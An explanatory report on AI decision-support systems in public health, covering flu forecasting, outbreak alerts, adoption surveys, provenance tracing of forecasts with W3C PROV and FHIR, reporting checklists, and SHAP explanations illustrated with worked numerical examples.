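# Tracing the outputs of public health AI systems to their data and methods

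## What do AI decision-support systems do in public health?

Public health agencies look after the health of whole populations. They count cases of disease, investigate outbreaks, inspect restaurants, run vaccination campaigns and advise governments in emergencies. A decision-support system is software that gives agency staff a prediction, alert, ranking or summary to use in making a decision. Many of the newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly machine learning. Officials decide whether to close a restaurant or order a vaccine, often relying on software and data that other people produced.

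### Models, features and training data

A model is a mathematical rule that turns inputs into an output. Each input variable is called a feature. A model that forecasts influenza might use last week's hospital admissions as one feature and the outdoor temperature as another. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) describes another feature, the volume of Google searches, which is available immediately, while US figures on flu admissions appear a week late.

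In some models, an expert writes the rule. A compartmental model, for instance, divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered and computes how many move from one group to the next. In machine learning, a computer finds the rule from past examples, called training data, by adjusting the numbers inside the model until its predictions for those examples come close to what happened. A model can fit its training data so closely that it predicts new cases poorly, which statisticians call overfitting. *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026) gives the example of a forecasting model that fits every nuance of past flu seasons but performs poorly in a new pandemic, when transmission and public behaviour no longer resemble the past.

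A language model is a machine-learning model that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating this prediction. It is a form of generative AI, which the guide *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, defines as AI that can create new content such as text, images, audio or code. A language model's output is harder to check than a forecast, because a reader can compare a predicted number with next month's counts, but a paragraph may contain a dozen claims that can each be right or wrong independently.

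### Four kinds of output

FluSight is an epidemic forecast that CDC has organised every year since 2013. Teams from universities, health departments and elsewhere submit predictions, and CDC publishes a combined forecast, called the ensemble. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* gives the expected number of new admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu in each state for the current week and the next two. The teams' methods range from classical statistics and compartmental models to neural networks, so only some of them are AI in the narrow sense. State officials and hospital managers can use the forecast to plan beds and staff. Wards can run short if the forecast is too low, while an overestimate can lead hospitals to pay for staff they do not need and make people take the next warning less seriously.

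A forecast's accuracy depends heavily on which model produced it. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that only 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. The FluSight ensemble, which combines the models' forecasts, ranked second in accuracy in the first season and fifth in the second. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) reports that the ensemble also beat prediction markets, where people bet money on the outcome, on every measure studied, though the comparison covered only 16 weekly markets between January and May 2026.

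Outbreak-detection software estimates how many emergency visits for a condition such as diarrhoea a county should see on a given day, and raises an alert when the real count exceeds the estimate by more than chance would readily explain. An epidemiologist in the health department typically receives the alert and decides whether to telephone hospitals or take samples. Setting a higher threshold for alerts reduces false alarms, which take hours to investigate and, when frequent, lead staff to ignore later alerts, but it also means that more outbreaks are missed and keep spreading. The Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), in *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), names Minnesota and California as states with AI-supported surveillance that can identify outbreaks weeks ahead of traditional systems, but it cites no evaluation for that claim.

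Food safety inspectors in the Chicago area use algorithms to predict which restaurants will violate the rules, according to *Public health harnessing AI to boost research* (Nicolaus, 2025). Inspectors can visit only a limited number of kitchens in a day, and the predictions help them choose where to go first. If the algorithm ranks a dangerous kitchen near the bottom, diners may fall ill, and the mistake is hard to discover because nobody has inspected the kitchen.

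Agencies and health systems also rank people by risk. The best-known failure comes from health care. Campbell describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm for predicting health risk. The algorithm's developers had used the cost of a person's care as a stand-in for the person's health. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. A nurse or programme manager who saw only the scores could not have noticed the error, because it came from the developers' choice of what to predict.

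Written summaries are the newest of these outputs. CDC has used AI to analyse unstructured grant reports. ASTHO says this saved more than 5,500 hours of labour, but that figure doesn't measure how often the output contained errors. *Beyond explainability* describes how the same technology can turn outbreak reports into structured records, and identifies the main danger of this use as "hallucination", in which the model produces made-up statements. An analyst or policy adviser who reads only the summary can't tell an invented case count from a real one. If the invented count reaches a public statement, the agency misinforms the public.

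### How many health departments use AI

Few health departments run systems of this kind themselves. The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) surveyed a random sample of 1,200 US local health departments in January and February 2024, and 43% responded. NACCHO's *2024 Public Health Informatics Profile Highlights Need for Increased Investments* (2024) reports that 5% used AI, most often to write communication materials. Among large departments, 24% used AI or planned to within a year, compared with 5% of small ones. TechTarget's *CHAI launches AI adoption support for public health agencies* reports, citing NACCHO, that 84% had no plans to use AI in the following year.

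State agencies have gone further in adopting AI, though mostly for office work. In ASTHO's 2025 survey of state and territorial agencies, about a third used no AI. Thirty per cent used it for administration, and the same share used it for writing content and reports. Only six agencies, or 14%, used it for anomaly detection, disease surveillance or predictive modelling, the category closest to forecasts and alerts.

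*AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) gives the latest local figures. In February 2026, 83% of responding districts knew of AI use among their staff, while 28% had a written policy. This does not mean that use rose from 5% to 83% in two years, because the survey covered only one state, 54 of its 111 districts answered, and the districts most interested in AI may have been the most likely to reply. Most districts that have adopted AI tools rely on free ones, and the question counted any known use, whether staff were drafting a newsletter with a chatbot or forecasting an epidemic.

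All of these surveys count only the agencies that operate AI, so they miss agencies that receive its output. For example, a county with no AI of its own may still use a FluSight forecast to plan for winter.

### How public health differs from bedside care

Most research on how people work with medical AI comes from clinics, where the person who gets the output can usually examine the patient. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reports on chest X-rays it classes as normal and passes the rest to a physician. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, it caught 99.8% of the abnormal scans but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones, so radiologists still had to read most of the normal scans. When a scan is passed to them, they can look at the same image the software analysed and disagree with its classification.

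A health official cannot check a forecast by examining the population it describes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers worked with the Virginia Department of Health on dashboards that combined data on people's movements, the places they visited and vaccine uptake. Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* that the dashboards guided reopening policies and the placement of vaccination sites. A badly placed site affects thousands of people, most of whom will never learn that a model helped determine its location.

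The data also travel further. The record of a flu admission may start as a laboratory result in a hospital and pass through a local or state health department to CDC before a forecasting team downloads it as part of a weekly total. At each handover somebody can delay a record, lose it or code it differently, and the person reading the forecast sees none of these steps. Campbell warns that when many agencies hold parts of the data in separate systems, slow or incompatible transfers can make a model less accurate just when officials need quick answers.

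The person reading an AI system's output may have no training in epidemiology. Health experts make most public health decisions, but in an emergency mayors and governors make some of the most important ones. Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues (2026), in *Impact, use, and implications of artificial intelligence in public health decision making*, give two reasons: these decisions involve economic and political matters as well as health, and leaders whom the public will hold responsible want control. Some powers, such as declaring a state emergency, also legally belong only to governors. There is little research on AI in these decisions. Out of 13,239 records, Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues found seven studies that met their criteria, all about COVID-19.

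### What "explainable" can mean

Half of the agencies that told ASTHO what their AI policies cover listed transparency and "explainability". The latter term covers three separate questions. Suppose a forecast shows a state's flu admissions rising from 600 this week to 900 next week, and the state's health director asks for an explanation.

She may want to know which data went into the forecast. Answering her means listing the admissions reported up to a certain date, perhaps search volumes, and any records that the forecasters corrected or left out. This requires provenance records, which document where data came from and what people did to them.

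She may instead be asking how the method works, which is the same for every state and week. The answer might describe a compartmental model, or gradient boosting, a machine-learning technique that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors of the trees before it.

Or she may want to know what raised this output from 600 to 900. It could be a jump in last week's admissions, a surge in searches or the time of year.

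A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. A team may publish all its data and code, yet an expert who reads through several hundred decision trees may still be unable to say why one state's figure rose. A chart may show search volumes as the reason for the rise but omit that a third of the state's hospitals had not yet reported. Kraemer and colleagues report that a participant in a World Health Organization forum found models built on familiar epidemiological methods easier to explain to decision-makers than machine learning. This remark is mainly about method and does not address whether those decision-makers could find out which data a model had used.

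People do not always want all three answers. Starke and colleagues cite evidence that physicians do not necessarily mind a diagnostic system they cannot explain, as long as it has been properly validated and they have other detailed information about it. That evidence is clinical, so it may not apply to a governor who is using a forecast and has no patient to examine.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

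A forecast is accurate if it matches what happened, so it can be wrong even when its explanation is complete. Trust is the user's belief that the system deserves to be followed, while reliance is the user's act of accepting or rejecting its output. Starke and colleagues call trust "warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they warn of unwarranted distrust, where users hold back from a system they have good grounds to trust. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, and overreliance means accepting wrong ones.

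In a hypothetical example, a system produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. If its developers add an explanation to each output and change nothing else, 80 are still right.

| | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that staff accept | 68 | 76 |
| Right outputs that staff reject | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs that staff accept | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong outputs that staff reject | 10 | 6 |

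The system's accuracy has not changed. Staff now accept 90 outputs, up from 78, and if asked, would probably say they trust the system more. But they also accept 14 of the 20 wrong outputs, up from 10.

Whether the explanation helps depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. With it, staff handle 82 outputs correctly instead of 78, because they reject eight fewer correct outputs but accept four more wrong ones. The explanation therefore does harm overall if accepting a wrong output is more than twice as bad as rejecting a correct one. It may well be worth having for outbreak alerts, because chasing a false alarm can take an afternoon, while dismissing a real one can lead to deaths. For machine-written summaries that feed a public statement on vaccine safety, the harm from accepting four more wrong summaries could easily outweigh the work saved by not rewriting eight correct ones by hand.

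## What does it mean to trace an output to its data and methods?

An output is traceable if someone can follow it back to the exact data, code, model version and human choices that produced it. Curcin (2016), in *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research*, distinguishes traceability from other properties that people often confuse with it. Research is auditable if outsiders can inspect some agreed part of it. It is replicable if they can repeat it with the same tools on the original data, and reproducible if they reach the same finding on new data. Traceability requires an unbroken chain of steps from the first capture of the data to the result. For example, a health department could make its forecasts auditable by showing an inspector its written method and last season's accuracy figures, yet be unable to identify which admission counts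 it used in the forecast of 14 January.

### The chain from hospital record to decision

Suppose a state health department forecasts flu admissions every Wednesday. The process has eight steps, which include hospitals sending in their counts, an analyst cleaning them, a program computing the forecast, and the department alerting hospitals if the forecast exceeds a threshold.

| Link | What to store | What nobody can settle if it is missing |
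|---|---|---|
| Original record | The laboratory result or admission note, with its date and a stable identifier | Whether the case was real and whether someone counted it twice |
| Agency report | The count each hospital sent, the time it arrived and the case definition in force | Whether a fall in cases reflects less disease or late reports |
| Cleaned dataset | The cleaning code and a list of every value that the code or an analyst changed or dropped | Whether someone deleted a real surge as an error |
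| Data snapshot | A copy of the data exactly as they stood when the system ran | Why the system produced this number when today's data give another |
| Code and model version | The code, the fitted model, its settings and the versions of the software around it | Whether a changed result comes from the data or from the software |
| Output | The complete output with its time and uncertainty range, including outputs that raised no alert | What the system produced before anyone rounded or shortened it |
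| Human edit | The text or number before and after, the editor's name and the reason | Whether the model or a person made the mistake |
| Decision | Who decided, what they had seen and what they chose | Whether the output affected anything |

These records can stay in different places, as long as each one includes an identifier for the record before it. For example, the hospital can keep the admission note and the department can keep the forecast.

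Cleaning is easy to overlook because a cleaned file looks normal. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (Lau, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) describes surveillance data in which some sources give dates and others week numbers, and in which country codes have two letters in one file and three in another. Somebody has to reconcile these formats. If the program they use matches week numbers to the wrong dates, it moves every count by seven days, and a reader can find the error only by checking the stored cleaning code.

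The same code produces a different machine-learning model when trained on different data, so storing the code is not enough to identify the model. In *Audit-as-code*, Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) describe tracing a prediction as recovering the exact model, the training run that produced it, the division of the data into training and test sets, and the steps that prepared the data. They identify each file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever the contents change. They also record the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, because training runs with different seeds can produce slightly different models.

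For a machine-written summary, the snapshot consists of the source documents and the instructions that staff gave the language model. Neves, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, describe a similar pharmacy system, which keeps more than 16,000 official documents with their versions and stores people's and machines' interpretations separately. This is a company's account of its own product, but the separation is useful anywhere. If a drug leaflet changes in June, a reader can still check a summary from May against the May version of the leaflet.

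Recording edits matters most when they improve the output. Suppose an analyst knows that two hospitals have not reported and raises a forecast from 115 to 140. If the department stores only the 140, anyone who later measures the model's accuracy will mistake her correction for part of the model's forecast.

### A forecast that changes after the fact

The program in this example uses a simple rule. It takes last week's admissions and multiplies them by their ratio to the admissions of the week before. On Wednesday 14 January, the database shows 125 admissions for the week ending 3 January, and every hospital has reported for that week. It shows 120 for the week ending 10 January. The forecast for the current week is

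120 × (120 ÷ 125) = 115.2

or 115 admissions. The alert threshold is 160, so the department sends no alert.

Over the next three weeks, hospitals send in late reports, and the count for the week ending 10 January rises from 120 to 150. Epidemiologists call these late additions backfill. With the final count, the same rule gives

150 × (150 ÷ 125) = 180

which is above the threshold. The late reports raised the count by 25% but the forecast by 56%, because the rule uses the latest count twice. A count of 142 would have been enough to trigger the alert, so the department missed it by 22 admissions that had happened but had not yet reached the database.

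In March, after a hard month in the hospitals, the health director asks why nobody warned them. An analyst opens the database, finds 125 and 150, runs the program and gets 180. She would reasonably suspect a bug in January's software, or a colleague who saw the alert and ignored it. A log entry showing that the system computed 115 rules out an ignored alert, but she still can't tell whether the software or the data was at fault. Only the data snapshot, which has 120 where the database now has 150, explains why there was no alert. From it, the department can see that it needs to fix either the reporting delay or the program's failure to allow for it.

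### Where a value came from and why it is there

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance, or origin, for a value that a database query returns. Where-provenance is the location in the source from which the query extracted the value. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the value appears in the result.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference between where-provenance and why-provenance with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour, and the answer includes an agency called BayTours. The where-provenance of its phone number is one cell in the agency table. The why-provenance of the BayTours result also includes rows from the tour table, because BayTours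 would not be in the answer without a boat tour. It offers two, to Santa Cruz and to Monterey, and either is enough. The why-provenance is therefore two sets of rows, called witnesses, each containing the agency's row and the row for one of the tours.

A program might list counties with unusual disease counts. It copies each county's name and contact details from an address file, but it selects the counties using their case reports. Someone who checks only the source of the names and contact details will find a correct address file but miss the case reports that put each county on the list.

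Cheney and colleagues also describe how-provenance, which records the way rows combine. If *a* stands for the agency's row and *s* and *m* for the two tours, the entry for BayTours is

*a* × *s* + *a* × *m*

where multiplication means that the query needed both rows together and addition means that either combination was sufficient. They show, too, that two queries can always return the same answer and yet have different provenance. An agency's name stands in both tables, for instance, and the programmer's wording determines which table the query copies it from. A trace therefore has to identify the version of the code even when a rewrite has left every output unchanged.

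These definitions become less informative when a program calculates its output. No cell in the department's database contained 115, so the forecast has no where-provenance in the strict sense. Its why-provenance is the counts 120 and 125 and the 245 admission records behind them. In a machine-learning model, every training record may have shifted the result slightly, so listing them all would not be useful. Training-data attribution, one of the post-hoc methods, estimates how much each record contributed.

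### Writing down the trace of one forecast

A trace that passes between organisations needs a common format. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published one that can be used in any field. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a data file or a forecast. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software.

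In W3C's notation, the record of the January forecast could look like this. The prefix "ex" marks names that the department has chosen itself.

```
entity(ex:snapshot-jan14, [ex:weekBefore="125", ex:lastWeek="120"])
entity(ex:ratio-rule-v2, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
entity(ex:forecast-jan14, [ex:admissions="115"])
activity(ex:run-jan14, 2026-01-14T09:00:00, 2026-01-14T09:01:00)
agent(ex:analyst, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
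agent(ex:department, [prov:type='prov:Organization'])

used(ex:run-jan14, ex:snapshot-jan14)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:forecast-jan14, ex:run-jan14)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:forecast-jan14, ex:snapshot-jan14)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:run-jan14, ex:analyst, ex:ratio-rule-v2)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:analyst, ex:department)

entity(ex:threshold, [ex:admissions="160"])
entity(ex:no-alert)
activity(ex:alert-check)
used(ex:alert-check, ex:forecast-jan14)
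used(ex:alert-check, ex:threshold)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:no-alert, ex:alert-check)

entity(ex:data-feb04, [ex:weekBefore="125", ex:lastWeek="150"])
wasDerivedFrom(ex:data-feb04, ex:snapshot-jan14,
               [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
```

The first block lists the things involved, and the second records how they are connected. The run used the snapshot and generated the forecast, and the analyst was responsible for the run, following version 2 of the ratio rule on behalf of the department. The third block records the comparison with the threshold. Without this block, there would be no record of the missing alert, because software that logs only its alerts stores nothing when it raises none. The final lines identify the February data as a revision of the snapshot, so the analyst in March can see that 120 and 150 are two versions of the same count.

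The record has separate lines for "used" and "wasDerivedFrom" because an activity can use something that has no effect on its product. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never applies it to the canvas. A forecasting program might load a file of search volumes but calculate its forecast without them. The standard does not specify how to establish that one thing influenced another, so a derivation line is a claim by whoever wrote the record and can be wrong.

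For this reason, a reader may also want to know who wrote the provenance record and when. W3C provides for this with the bundle, a named set of provenance statements with its own provenance. A record that the software wrote on 14 January deserves more confidence than one that an analyst reconstructed in March, already knowing that the hospitals had filled up.

The standards organisation Health Level Seven (HL7) has adapted this model for health records. It maintains FHIR, a format that many health organisations use to exchange data. HL7's *Resource Provenance*, part of the draft of FHIR's sixth release, defines a record for a single activity, with fields for what the activity produced (the "target"), what it used (the "entity") and who was responsible (the "agent"). A chain with eight links therefore needs a series of these records. The format has separate fields for when something occurred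 and when someone recorded it, which would expose the March reconstruction. Hospitals can attach these records to individual laboratory results, so FHIR can cover the beginning of the chain, long before a forecasting team receives a weekly total.

A valid FHIR record can still omit what the analyst needs. The format requires at least one target and one agent but makes the list of inputs optional, so a record that names the forecast and the analyst but not the snapshot would still be valid. HL7 also does not require every system to keep versions of its data, although a reference must include the version if versions need to be distinguished. If the reference points only to "the admissions table", anyone who follows it in March will find the March figure, 150.

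### What the reporting checklists require

Researchers have also written checklists of what a publication should disclose about its data and methods, and two of them apply directly to public health numbers.

GATHER, the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting, covers estimates such as the number of asthma cases in each country. Many of these estimates come largely from statistical models, which fill gaps in the data. Stevens, Hogan and Boerma (2016), in *Improving reporting of health estimates*, note that for more than half of the 35 health indicators in a World Health Organization (WHO) report, fewer than 75% of countries had data. A minister may therefore be reading a figure for a country that supplied no usable measurements. Cokljat, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting of health estimates prior to GATHER*, describe GATHER as a minimum list of 18 items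 for every study that publishes such estimates. According to *Global estimates of country health indicators*, GATHER requires researchers to disclose which data they used, make those data available to others and explain how to access the computer code. They must also describe how they found the data, state their criteria for including and excluding data, and identify any ad hoc exclusions.

Meeting these requirements does not make an estimate accurate. Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues say in *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage* that compliance does not indicate an estimate's quality, only that users have the key information they need to judge it. This is easy to forget when reviewers convert the checklist into a score, as *Systematic review of the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery indicators* does with a "quality assessment tool" that rates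 each item low, intermediate or high. A badly wrong estimate can score well on such a tool if its producers report everything they did.

EPIFORGE 2020 is the corresponding checklist for epidemic forecasts. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) developed it over several rounds of voting with 46 modellers and model users, and published it in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. They ask forecasters to identify the origin of their data, ideally with a permanent identifier, and to describe how they filled in missing values and treated outliers. Forecasters should publish the source data and the model code or state why they cannot. They should also say whether they made the forecast in real time or retrospectively, because a retrospective forecast may use counts that were not yet available on the forecast date.

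Neither checklist covers the whole chain. Both address published studies, so they do not cover the forecast that a department emails to hospitals on a Wednesday. Neither requires a record of the changes staff made to an individual output or of the decision that followed. EPIFORGE's items on data do not distinguish first-published counts from revised ones, so a team that uploads the current version of its file would supply 150 when the forecast had used 120. The checklists also do not require anyone to run the code and check whether it reproduces the published number.

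Compliance has also been poor in at least one field. *Models for estimating and projecting global, regional and national prevalence*, a systematic review of asthma models, found that 20 of 108 studies provided their final input data or a description of them, and 5 provided code. Most of the studies predate GATHER, but only 3 of the 20 later studies followed it. The review judged 16 studies reproducible. According to its own reference lists, only two of those 16 had shared their code, so "reproducible" cannot mean that someone reran each study's code and got the same numbers. *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors*, part of the Global Burden of Disease Study 2021, shows that large projects can do better. It reports compliance with GATHER, publishes its statistical code and gives the exact versions of the three programming tools it used.

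Curcin argues that reporting standards of this kind can provide auditability but never traceability, because people assemble the reports afterwards from notes and scattered files, making mistakes and leaving things out. He wants software to record the trace automatically as it runs. That seems right for a weekly forecast, since analysts are unlikely to fill in a long checklist for each one.

### Rerunning a past output

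An analyst can test traceability by reproducing a past output from the stored record alone and comparing the results. For the January forecast, she would load the snapshot with 125 and 120, run version 2 of the rule and expect 115. If she gets 180, the stored data are not the data that the system used. An update to the surrounding software can also stop the program from starting, even if the department has kept the code.

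The comparison has to use the full output. Any count for last week from 0 to 141 produces "no alert", so a test that compared only the alerts would pass even if the snapshot were badly wrong. Models that involve chance need either a stored random seed or a tolerance that the department sets before the test, because an analyst who chooses the tolerance after seeing the difference can make almost anything pass.

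People tend to investigate outputs that led to trouble, and staff may have documented those with unusual care. A department will get a more accurate estimate of how much of its work it can trace if it draws ten past outputs at random every quarter from all weeks, including quiet ones.

The test reruns the forecast from the snapshot, so it cannot detect that a hospital counted the same patient twice. Finding such errors requires checking reports against the original registers. The test also cannot replay the analyst's edit or the director's decision, so the department has to rely on written records for those. The January forecast passes the test, but that is no evidence of its accuracy, because a bad rule gives the same bad forecast every time.

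### Privacy, secrecy, changing models and cost

Public health data come from patients, and protecting their privacy can make an output harder to trace. If a small county had one flu admission last week, and the patient was a child, neighbours may be able to work out who it was. Publishing a series of snapshots increases this risk, because a reader can subtract Monday's counts from Tuesday's to see each new case. Agencies therefore often withhold small counts, and outsiders cannot rerun a forecast from the incomplete data.

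A trace can still exist without being public. In W3C's worked example, some of the documents are restricted, and the provenance record refers to them only by their identifiers. HL7 also allows references that the reader cannot open, as long as each one identifies a single thing unambiguously. The department could publish the identifier and hash of its snapshot and let an authorised auditor do the rerun. The auditor could use the hash to check that nobody had replaced the file. However, anyone could recover small counts by hashing all the plausible values and looking for a match, unless the department adds a secret random string to the data before computing the hash.

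Another solution is to send the question to the data. Curcin describes TRANSFoRm, a European project on primary care medical records, in which researchers sent queries to the places that held the data. Software there translated each query into the local format, and a person could approve it before the result went back. That result might be only a count of patients, so an auditor could check a total this way without seeing any records. Under either arrangement, the public has to trust the auditor, which is worse than having open data but much better than having no trace.

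A company that sells a forecasting system may refuse to show its code. Pollett and colleagues accept intellectual property as a valid reason for withholding code and ask only for a brief justification. The rerun test is still possible if the vendor gives each version a number and a hash, keeps old versions working, and lets the agency run them on stored snapshots. The test establishes which version produced an output and whether the agency's records are complete, but it does not reveal the method. The commercial algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for health would have passed every rerun while still underrating the needs of Black patients. An agency that cannot see the code should at least insist on knowing what quantity the model predicts and which data it learned from.

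Many agencies use language models that run on a vendor's computers. The vendor can change the model without changing its name, and the agency then can't rerun last month's summary on the original model. Muhammad and colleagues describe a wider problem, in which models, data, instructions and settings change so often that a review can be out of date by the time the system is in use. Some vendors offer fixed versions, which help until the vendor retires them. If an agency has the computers and staff, it can also download and keep a model that its developer has released for others to run. Otherwise, it can store the instructions, the source documents, the version label and the complete answer. It can also give the model the same test questions every week, which may reveal that something has changed. Neither measure preserves the model that produced the answer, which is a good reason to have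 a person check every claim in an important public statement against the stored documents.

Saving a full copy of a table of counts every day costs little. A table with one number per day for each of 3,000 counties has about 1.1 million rows a year. At 20 bytes a row, that is 22 megabytes, and a year of daily copies takes about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A department can avoid most of that storage by saving only the values that changed, with the dates between which each value stood in the database. Individual patient records, genetic sequences and large models need far more space. Curcin says a system must be able to handle the growth of provenance data, but he also points to the difficulty of changing established medical software, which nobody can replace without major investment and disruption. It is hard to persuade people to pay for a change whose benefit they cannot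 see yet. A small health department will probably find staff time harder to come by than storage. It could begin with dated snapshots, which need little more than a scheduled copy and would have been enough to answer the director's question in March. How long an agency must keep such logs is partly a legal matter.

### What a full trace leaves unexplained

For the ratio rule, the trace also explains the forecast. Anyone who has the two counts and the formula can see why the forecast was 115 and what would have made it higher. If the department replaced the rule with several hundred decision trees that also used temperature, a rerun could still match the original exactly. But the director could not learn from the provenance record whether the forecast was low because of the admissions or the mild weather.

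*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trace-based explanations, which describe how a system arrived at its result, from feature-based explanations, which identify the inputs that most influenced the output. The paper adds that provenance is often too detailed for the person who wants to understand the system, and proposes a chatbot that answers questions from the provenance record. In a small trial, another language model rated the chatbot's answers on average 4.2 to 5 out of 5 for correctness and 3.4 to 4 for transparency. The users were also simulated, so the trial cannot show whether a health official would understand the answers.

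Muhammad and colleagues score traceability and explainability separately and use the lower score as the basis for their overall rating, so a system with perfect records and a model no one can explain still rates poorly. Public health has a practical reason to want both. Lau and colleagues point out that rising case numbers can come from waning immunity, a change in behaviour or a new variant, and each calls for a different response. A deep-learning model may forecast the rise accurately without showing which of these caused it. Even a complete account of how the model weighed its inputs might not identify the cause, since a model can rely on search volumes that merely happen to rise along with the disease. But with the stored model and snapshot, an analyst can change one input at a time, rerun the model and see how far the forecast moves.

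## How do post-hoc methods explain a prediction?

Post-hoc methods are separate procedures for explaining a model's predictions after it has been built. In a simple case, an analyst changes one input, reruns the model and notes how far the forecast moves. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) contrasts post-hoc methods with "ante-hoc" approaches, where people can follow the model's own reasoning, as with a decision tree or a set of rules. It also distinguishes local explanations, which cover one prediction, from global ones, which cover the model's overall behaviour. Model-agnostic methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so an analyst can apply them to both neural networks and compartmental models.

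Changing one input at a time gives confusing results when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a model forecasts a county's weekly flu admissions from two inputs, the amount of flu virus in sewage (the wastewater signal) and the number of emergency visits for flu-like illness. Its average forecast is 100 admissions, and this week's forecast is 160. With only this week's wastewater signal, the forecast would be 130, and with only this week's emergency visits, it would be 120. Adding each input separately raises the forecast by 30 and 20 above the average, or 50 in total, although the full forecast is 60 above the average. Removing each input separately from the full forecast lowers it by 40 and 30, or 70 in total. The totals differ because the model adds an extra 10 admissions when both inputs are high. Adding inputs one at a time misses that 10, and removing them one at a time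 counts it twice.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earn it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the difference between the prediction and the average prediction as the payoff. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), explains why a prediction is higher or lower than average by assigning each feature a share of the difference.

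The calculation starts from the average prediction and adds the features one at a time, crediting each with the change in the prediction that follows. Because each feature's credit depends on the order, the method averages its credit over every possible order.

| Order | Credit to wastewater | Credit to emergency visits |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater, then visits | 130 − 100 = 30 | 160 − 130 = 30 |
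| Visits, then wastewater | 160 − 120 = 40 | 120 − 100 = 20 |
| Mean | 35 | 25 |

The credits of 35 and 25 add up to exactly the 60 admissions above the average, because each feature receives half of the extra 10. For any number of features, the credit φ of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S with *i*) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. f(S) is the expected forecast when only the features in S have this week's values. |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, this share is always one half, so the credit for wastewater is ½ × 30 + ½ × 40 = 35.

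Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to split a prediction into a sum of credits that has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the average and the credits add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets no credit. If a county has no wastewater sampling, wastewater cannot explain its forecast.
- Consistency: if developers change the model so that a feature contributes more than before, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its credit does not fall.

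These properties still leave the analyst two choices that can change the credits. One is which average to compare the forecast with. If the analyst uses other winter weeks, whose average forecast might be 140, the credits have to add up to 20 instead of 60, although neither the model nor the forecast has changed. A chart of SHAP values therefore needs to show which average was used.

The other choice is how to leave a feature out, since most models cannot run with an input missing. To leave out emergency visits, for example, the usual method is to keep this week's wastewater signal, fill in emergency visits from many past weeks, run the model on each combination and average the results. This assumes that the features vary independently. In a flu season they rise together, so some of the combinations hardly ever occur in practice, which is one way these explanations can go wrong.

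The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, from 4 with two features to more than a billion with thirty, so SHAP software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's exact credit is its coefficient times its difference from its average. If each emergency visit adds 0.5 admissions to the forecast and there were 50 more visits than average, visits get a credit of 25.

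### What SHAP showed about flu forecasts in Anhui

The provincial Center of Disease Control and Prevention in Anhui, eastern China, has used SHAP on its own flu forecast. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting*, combined weekly flu surveillance from 2015 to 2025 with laboratory results and weather data. They fitted three models: ARIMA, a classical method that extrapolates from past values; Prophet, which separates trend from season; and XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program. They combined the models' forecasts using the weights that best fitted the training data. On the test season, from September 2024 to May 2025, the combined forecast accounted for 94% of the variation in cases, compared with 88% for Prophet, the best single model.

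Part of this system needs no post-hoc method. The combined forecast is 0.405 times Prophet's forecast plus 0.952 times XGBoost's, and ARIMA has a weight of zero. The weights show that XGBoost matters most. But XGBoost consists of dozens of trees, so the weights don't show which data drove the forecast.

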